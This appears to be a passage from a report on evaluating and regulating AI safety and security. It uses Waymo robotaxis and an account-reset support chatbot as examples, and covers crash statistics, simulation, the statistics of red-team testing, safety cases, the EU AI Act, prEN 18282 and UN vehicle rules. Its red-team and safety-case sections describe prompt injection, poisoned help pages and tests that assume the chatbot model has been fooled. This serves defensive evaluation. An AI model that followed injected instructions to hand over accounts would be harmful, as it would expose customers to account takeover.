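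Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. The large reduction at intersections counts against this explanation, since this braking mostly prevents a car from hitting the one in front. Waymo also cites a study carried out with the insurer Swiss Re that found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent human-driven models.

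About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, because crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, and those don't depend on having passengers.

### Deaths, freeways and attacks

The evidence is much weaker on deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.1 over the 50 million miles Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

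Even with more miles driven, it is still unsettled whether Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* finds one death in federal crash reports on Waymo between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell, and an oncoming car then hit the rider. If that was the only fatal crash in Waymo's 271 million miles, the rate is below 1.75 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence, compared with 2.2 for human drivers. A second fatal crash would raise that limit to 2.3, above the human rate, so one more crash could overturn the conclusion. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

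A Waymo can be involved in a death without being at fault. In a later case in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Crash rates for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong, so comparing them with Waymo's rate is fair only if Waymo counts such crashes too.

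Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched its car. It therefore excludes a crash described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, regardless of who was to blame. An SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same kinds of streets. That evidence doesn't establish how the cars would perform in snow or against someone trying to fool their sensors, and it doesn't apply to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the present reporting system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

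Being safer than the average driver may also be too low a standard, since that average includes drunk and aggressive drivers. Waymo says its crash statistics aren't meant to establish how safe is safe enough.

### What simulation can add

Developers can test a self-driving taxi in dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur. In scenario testing, they describe a situation, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, and vary details like the child's speed, the lighting and the taxi's distance. They can run a few versions on a test track and thousands in a simulator.

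Simulating dangerous situations can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a self-driving taxi meets a potentially fatal situation once every 10,000 miles. To match the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, it must fail in no more than about one of every 9,200 such situations. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 27,500 simulated situations without a failure, instead of 275 million miles of driving.

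This calculation is valid only if the developer has estimated the frequency correctly, included every important kind of situation and built a simulator that gives the right outcome. If one situation in 5,000 would kill someone on the road but looks safe in the simulator, the real death rate is about twice the limit. Running a million more simulations wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all contain the same error.

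A small error in a simulator's physics can make a collision look like a miss. Suppose the simulator uses the stopping distance from the earlier example, 23 metres at 50 km/h, so the simulated taxi stops just short of a child 25 metres away. On a wet road where the real taxi can brake at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 6, it would hit the child at about 13 km/h.

Developers can check a simulator by repeating real drives in it. They feed in the recorded positions of other road users and compare the simulated taxi's braking, steering and detections with the real taxi's. They should also predict the results of new track tests before running them, because a simulator adjusted to reproduce old results can still get new ones wrong. If the safety argument relies on emergency braking, these checks need to cover emergency braking as well as ordinary drives.

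Simulated people are harder to check than simulated brakes. A real cyclist may swerve when a taxi hesitates, but a cyclist replayed from a recording follows the same path whatever the taxi does. Software that makes the cyclist react solves this problem but adds another model that needs checking. Testers of support chatbots have a similar problem when a language model plays the customers, because it may write clear, patient messages, while a person in crisis might send fragments or change the subject.

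Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause, because the sample contains only crashes of human-driven cars.

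### What a red team's results can support

A successful attack by a red team proves that a weakness exists, at least in the version tested. A failed one proves much less. Suppose each attempt to take over an account has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

To keep that chance below 1%, the company would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

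The formula for failure-free driving also works for independent attack attempts. If 300 attempts all fail, the success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The red team would need about 60,000 attempts, all failing, to show that the success rate is below one in 20,000, the rate at which fraud stopped being profitable in the earlier example.

Even 60,000 failed attacks would be weaker evidence of security than 60,000 failure-free miles would be of safe driving. Future traffic will mostly resemble current traffic, so past miles are a fair sample of future ones. Failed attacks cover only what one red team thought of, and the next attacker may think of one that works.

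The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose a team sends 1,000 messages, with 50 versions of each of 20 ideas. If all the versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the team has effectively made only 20 attempts. When all 20 fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar ideas that would work is about 14%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent attempts.

A red-team report therefore has to describe the search as well as its result. For the account chatbot, it might include the following details, all invented for this example:

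| Item | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| System | Exact versions of the model, its instructions, filters and tools |
| Success | Any access to, or change to, an account without its owner's confirmation |
| Budget | Six specialists for four weeks, plus 60,000 automated messages |
| Knowledge | All instructions and tool descriptions, but not the model's weights |
| Stopping rule | Spend the whole budget, even after a success |
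| Result | Successes per attempt and per idea, including those found before any repairs |

The stopping rule matters because a company could keep testing until it gets a good result. If 1% of attacks succeed, a round of 300 attempts has about a 5% chance of finding nothing. A company that runs 14 such rounds without fixing anything has an even chance of at least one clean round, and publishing only that round would be misleading. Repairs between rounds are welcome, but the report should still include the earlier successful attacks, since they show how easily the team found weaknesses.

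A failed search is also stronger evidence of security when the team knows more about the system. If specialists who have read the chatbot's instructions find nothing in a month, that is better evidence than if people guessing in a public contest find nothing in an afternoon. Neither result supports a claim that the chatbot is secure against everyone.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

None of these methods is enough alone. A safety case combines them by stating a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Some regulators require a safety case, and writing one is also a practical way to find out what is missing.

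For the taxi, the claim might be that on approved streets, in approved weather and with a particular software version, it seriously injures or kills people less often than a stated limit. The argument divides the possible causes of harm into groups and tries to show that each is under control:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi reaches a safe stop when a part fails | Tests that disable parts during a drive; verified braking logic | A shared cause that disables the backup too |
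| It detects and avoids people when all parts work | Crash record, track tests, checked simulations | Rare scenes and effects of the latest update |
| Attacks on its sensors seldom lead to a collision | Tests on a complete vehicle with stated equipment | New methods of attack |
| The fleet copes when many cars need help at once | A rehearsed blackout with a realistic number of requests | An event larger than the rehearsal |

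A stronger argument is possible for the chatbot because of how the company designed the password reset. The claim is that someone who controls everything the model does still can't take over another person's account.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't choose where the reset link goes | Inspection and proof of the short program that sends it | Another part of the system that skips this program |
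| Only someone with access to a registered contact can finish the reset | Tests of expired, reused and guessed links | A stolen phone or a hacked email account |
| Staff don't give accounts to impostors | Test calls by people with false documents | A more convincing impostor |
| The owner can stop a wrongful reset | Timed trials of warnings and the 24-hour limit | An owner who doesn't see the warning |

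To test this claim, the company can let the red team operate the chatbot's tools directly, as if it had already fooled the model. The testers then have to search only a few functions with a few inputs each, which they can cover far more thoroughly than every possible conversation. The taxi's case can't use this approach for perception, so it has to rely much more on statistics.

### Objections to safety cases

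The people who write a safety case usually want to release the product, so they may look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. Much of that evidence may be weak, and a hundred pages of weak evidence can look impressive without changing the conclusion much. Suppose 99% of safe chatbots pass a certain test, but so do 90% of unsafe ones. If a chatbot has a 50% chance of being safe before the test, passing raises that chance to only about 52%.

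A safety case can also depend on an unstated assumption. A case for Meta's account assistant might have assumed that the software compared every new email address with the one on file. One for Waymo's remote assistance might have assumed that requests for help arrive at a steady rate. Both assumptions turned out to be wrong, but they would probably have seemed too obvious to mention beforehand.

The usual answer to the first problem is independent review. Owotogbe and colleagues list 44 requirements for robustness audits, including independent review, controls on conflicts of interest, and enough access to judge the claim. A reviewer who can only send messages to a chatbot can find failures but can't tell whether another code path skips the ownership check. For that, the reviewer needs access to the code and to records of how the company built and tested the system. If a supplier won't give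 access to its model, the audit report should state how this limits the conclusion.

Even an independent reviewer has a reason to be lenient if the company pays them and can replace them, and a reviewer from the same profession as the developers may share their assumptions. The company can reduce both problems by rewarding reviewers for finding serious flaws and by publishing their objections with its answers.

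Writing down doubts helps expose unstated assumptions. The team making the argument lists what could make each part false, then either answers each doubt with evidence or marks it as open. For the chatbot, one doubt is that the company's mobile app might reset passwords through older code. An engineer can check this in an afternoon. A doubt about unknown attacks can't be answered in the same way, but the company can decide in advance how much harm it could tolerate and what would make it switch off the tool.

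Owotogbe and colleagues also call for a new assessment when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change. They derived most of their requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The ratings were 81% favourable, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the requirements catch dangerous systems more often.

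## What laws and standards require, before and after release

A company that writes a safety case voluntarily can choose its own acceptance criterion. Laws require particular protections, tests and reports for some products, but very few set an acceptable failure rate. The EU's broadest rule on AI robustness does not apply directly to driverless taxis or ordinary support chatbots, so most of the legal requirements for these products come from other laws.

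### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces in full, requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having backups. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

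High-risk systems must also withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Article 15 lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It doesn't list prompt injection, but the general duty covers it because a hidden instruction changes the system's output. The duty applies less clearly when a suicidal customer rephrases a question until a chatbot answers, because he is an authorised user. That case probably fits better under the duty to withstand errors that arise from interaction with people.

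Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Article 13 extends this requirement to the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity, so a hospital should be able to learn how well an AI system that reads scans performed on altered images as well as ordinary ones.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them because the standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as judging creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, such as a medical device.

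Older systems get a further exemption. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a medical AI system on 1 August 2028, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that starts selling two days later must comply immediately. The exemption avoids disrupting products already in use, but it gives companies a reason to release early and to put off a redesign that might make the product safer. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

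### Why neither example is directly covered

Software that steers and brakes a taxi is clearly a safety component. The July amendment excludes AI used only for convenience, so a screen that shows passengers the news wouldn't count. It includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) cites lane assistance as a convenience feature that may still qualify as a safety component.

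Vehicles have their own approval laws, which the AI Act lists in Section B of its first annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in these products, and Article 15 isn't one of them. Instead, two amendments to vehicle law require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes rules for AI safety components (European Commission, *Article 109*; Mishcon de Reya, *Article 107 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*). Vehicle rules can therefore include the substance of Article 15, but the Commission has room to adapt it. The July amendment moved machinery, such as factory robots, to the same arrangement.

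A support chatbot usually falls outside Article 15 for a different reason. Apart from regulated products, a system is high-risk only if its intended purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, another law firm's summary, explains that a system with a purpose outside these areas can't be high-risk on this ground. Resetting customers' passwords isn't a listed purpose, even if the chatbot could give strangers access to a million accounts. The law classifies systems by purpose, which is a poor guide to how much harm a chatbot could do once it has authority over accounts.

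Other versions of the chatbot could be high-risk, such as one that judges whether a bank's customers are creditworthy or one that recommends drug doses at a clinic. A telephone assistant that infers distress from a caller's voice could count as emotion recognition, which the Act lists as a high-risk use of biometric data. A chatbot that detects distress only from typed words uses no biometric data, so the same safeguard could face much stricter rules by phone than by text.

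*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) add that a software update or remote service can also be high-risk if it meets the conditions for product-related AI.

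A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly prohibited such a change. This helps companies that build on a language model, because they can't inspect how its developer trained it. But an original provider could avoid having to help by prohibiting every high-risk use in advance.

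### A draft standard for AI security

Article 15 leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has accepted and listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside inspection, if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it also applies standards or official specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

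prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is a draft standard from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the security part of Article 15. It covers the five attack classes that Article 15 names, adds a clause on threats to generative AI, and defines direct and indirect prompt injection. Its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a model retrieves while in use, so it covers an intruder who edits a company's help page.

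For each of the five classes, the draft groups protections into five kinds of measure. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Measure | A false refund rule in a help page | Stickers that alter speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Only two named editors can publish pages | The developer trains the sign reader on altered signs |
| Detect | Software raises an alarm when a refund amount changes | The taxi compares each sign with a map |
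| Respond | The chatbot stops using the page | The taxi obeys the lower of the two limits |
| Resolve | Staff restore the page and contact misinformed customers | The city removes the stickers and the developer corrects the model |
| Control | A daily cap limits refunds whatever the page contains | No sign can raise the taxi's speed above a fixed maximum |

The testing clauses cover poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential data, exploitation of the model, and red-team tests that combine methods. They also address what testers assume an attacker knows, when a change during the system's life should trigger new tests, and which results are acceptable. A reported attack success rate is meaningful only with these details.

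According to the draft's principles, nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk, and the draft's measures don't guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another, provided it justifies the choice in its documentation. That flexibility is sensible while defences are immature, but it could become a loophole if authorities accept weak justifications.

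The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a company could follow every clause on prompt injection and still lack the email check that was missing at Meta.

The public enquiry on the draft ran from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). A formal vote comes later. Because prEN 18282 is still a draft, it isn't yet a European standard, and following it gives providers no presumption that they comply with the law.

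### How much is "appropriate"?

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticise Article 15 for not defining the level of robustness it requires. They point out that one paragraph requires an "appropriate" level, while another requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". These wordings can lead to different designs. A developer might reasonably decide that two backup computers are appropriate, but a third would nearly always make the system slightly more resilient, so "as resilient as possible", read literally, sets no limit on how many to add.

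Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 contains no parameters, metrics or acceptable limits. They fear that broad standards will leave too much to interpretation and lead to superficial compliance, where a provider runs a convenient test and declares the result sufficient. They note that the existing European document on the robustness of neural networks gives only an overview of assessment methods, and that many other kinds of AI have no such guidance.

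The EU AI Act is difficult to turn into practical checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists robustness checks such as stress testing, deliberate faults, monitoring for drift, red teaming and a way to transfer control to a person. The list is useful for finding omissions, but several checks cover only whether an activity took place. A chatbot would pass a check that red teaming happened even if the red team took over an account on every attempt.

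A single numerical limit in law wouldn't suit every system, because a chatbot that quotes opening hours and a self-driving taxi that detects pedestrians need very different limits. A fixed benchmark would also become outdated, and developers could train their systems to pass it. Some tasks have no clear right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

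It is better to set numerical limits for specific uses. Galisai (2026), in a white paper on European AI standards, proposes general standards for processes and evidence, with sector-specific profiles that set the limits. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a similar division, plus a shared collection of tests that providers can help to update. The scope of prEN 18282 includes objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate, which could meet part of their criticism, but it still ties the appropriate level of security to the system's purpose and circumstances.

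EU vehicle law already contains an example of such a number. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion for market introduction. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, or 0.4 per 100 million, compared with 1.09 for US traffic in 2013. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence would take

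3.0 × 10 million hours × 25 mph = 750 million miles

without a death, nearly three times the distance that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The figure is only indicative, and manufacturers may use other methods. But it gives an authority something to compare with a company's evidence, which "appropriate" does not.

### UN rules for vehicles

Many countries, including EU members, the UK and Japan, base their vehicle approval on UN regulations. Under this system, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it.

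UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires the manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the system it uses to identify, test and respond to security risks. The authority then checks how the manufacturer applied that system to the particular type of vehicle. An annex lists threats to servers, communication channels, software updates and other parts. The list covers remote hijacking better than attacks such as placing a sticker on a road sign, but manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. The protections must be proportionate, and the regulation sets no maximum attack success rate.

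UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026, requires automated driving systems to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful" human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, and it allows an authority to judge single situations. For example, a self-driving taxi that passes a stopped school bus fails the standard even if it hits nobody and its fleet has an excellent crash record.

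An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, quantifies such a driver. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a full deceleration of 0.774 times gravitational acceleration. At 50 km/h, this driver travels about 16 metres before braking and another 17 while braking, or 33 metres in total. A taxi that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops from the same speed in about 23 metres.

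Regulation 157 uses a model of a human driver as a standard for responding to vehicles that cut in on motorways. A hypothetical case involving a pedestrian suggests that a human standard works better as a minimum than as a target. Suppose a woman steps into the road 28 metres ahead of a self-driving taxi. The taxi could stop, but the model driver would hit her. If regulators judged the taxi only by that driver, they would excuse a collision it should have avoided.

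Regulation 185 also requires a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. The manufacturer must present a safety case, and the vehicle must have a fallback for faults and for conditions outside its approved range. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the fleet and report safety problems. The regulation isn't yet in force. Countries have six months from its official notification to object, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth do.

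### How the United States differs

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without government approval before sale. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. No federal standard specifies how well driving software must drive. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans to revise standards written for human drivers, including those on gear displays, windscreen wipers and lights. These changes would make it easier to sell a car without manual controls, but they wouldn't require a test of whether it can detect pedestrians.

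A car that doesn't meet an existing standard needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would raise that limit and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

For now, states do much of the regulating before and during operation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could ban Waymo's driverless cars from freeways within days because companies need its permit to operate there. But protection varies by state, and each regulator has to find its own experts.

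The American approach lets companies put useful vehicles on the road sooner and relies on recalls to correct mistakes. The UN approach can catch a weak safety process before anyone gets hurt, but it can't reliably catch rare perception errors because no approval test covers enough scenes. Countries with type approval therefore need monitoring after release as much as countries without it.

### Chatbots and medical software

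Since August 2026, companies in the EU have had to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This is often the only AI Act duty for a company that runs a support chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model has more duties. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models that requires extensive security measures and protection against misuse. But the four risks that developers must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and stolen shopping accounts don't fit well under any of them.

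The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data in proportion to the risk, whether the weakness is in a language model or in ordinary code. Consumer law covers false promises, and the ruling against Air Canada shows that a company can be liable for its chatbot's statements even without a law specific to AI.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products released after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which matters when a chatbot responds badly to someone in crisis. A purely financial loss, like Jake Moffatt's airfare, isn't enough.

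California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to form a continuing social relationship with the user. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must refer them to crisis services. Both laws exempt chatbots used only for customer service. The exemption makes sense for rules such as New York's regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, which would be pointless in a two-minute chat about a parcel. It is harder to justify for the crisis protocol, since a suicidal customer may write to any public chatbot and a prepared message with a helpline number takes little effort to add.

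Medical software faces stricter requirements. US law requires makers of connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of the software components in each device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to review an application without them. Its cybersecurity guidance also recommends threat models and security testing. In the EU, unlike the taxi, medical AI that needs an outside assessment will generally have to meet Article 15 from August 2028.

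The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, but excludes vehicles and medical devices that have their own security rules. It would normally cover a shop's mobile app, including the online services the app needs to work, but not a chatbot that exists only on a website. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will also count as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act.

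### After release

Most of these laws require companies to monitor their products after release. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must have a monitoring plan. The July amendment replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027. Companies can choose measures that suit their product, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans.

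Reporting deadlines vary widely:

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, since September 2026 | A weakness that attackers are exploiting | First warning within 24 hours, details within 72 |
| EU data protection law | A breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours |
| US crash-reporting order | A driverless-car crash that kills someone or puts them in hospital | 5 days |
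| US vehicle recall rules | A safety defect the manufacturer has identified | 5 working days |
| EU AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| US medical device rules | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused | Usually 30 days |
| UN Regulation 155 | Results of security monitoring | At least once a year |

Reporting deadlines usually run from when the company learns of the problem, so a short deadline does little if the company isn't monitoring for problems. No reporting deadline would have helped Meta's customers during the 44 days before Meta discovered the breach, but an alarm for password resets sent to unfamiliar addresses might have.

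A vulnerability report should lead to a fix. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Product Liability Directive can make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a missing security update. Authorities can order recalls of vehicles and medical devices.

Updates can require new approval. Under UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must check whether each software update affects anything the authority approved, and apply for an extension if it does. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. The FDA, however, lets a manufacturer describe future changes to an AI model, and the tests each must pass, in its original application. If the manufacturer keeps to the plan, it can release those changes without applying again.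 The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn.

Reviewing every update before release would keep vehicles with known faults on the road longer. Waymo installed its school bus fix in 12 days. If an authority had taken eight weeks to approve it, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have covered 16 million miles with the fault in that time. But an earlier update had caused the fault. A reasonable rule would let companies restrict a system immediately, such as by keeping taxis off certain roads, and require review before they give it new abilities or change how it makes decisions.

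The table shows how the main duties apply to the two examples.

| Duty | Driverless taxi | Support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Level of robustness | At least a competent and careful driver under UN Regulation 185, once in force; no federal level in the US | No general level; Article 15 applies only to high-risk uses |
| Security | Certified management system and protected vehicle type under UN Regulation 155 | Data protection law; Cyber Resilience Act if part of an app |
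| Approval before release | Type approval in the EU; self-certification and, in some states, a permit in the US | None, unless it is a medical device or another regulated product |
| Fallback | Required by UN Regulation 185 | Crisis protocol for companion chatbots in California and New York, but not for customer service |
| Monitoring | Of the whole fleet, for safety and security | Security of personal data; a formal plan only for high-risk uses |
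| Incident reports | Crashes, defects and security problems | Data breaches; exploited weaknesses in an app |
| Repairs | Recall, by software update or limits on driving | Security updates for an app; correction of inaccurate personal data |
| Updates | New approval if they affect approved features | Usually none; new assessment for major changes to high-risk systems |
| Compensation | Traffic and product liability law | Consumer law for false promises; product liability for injuries |
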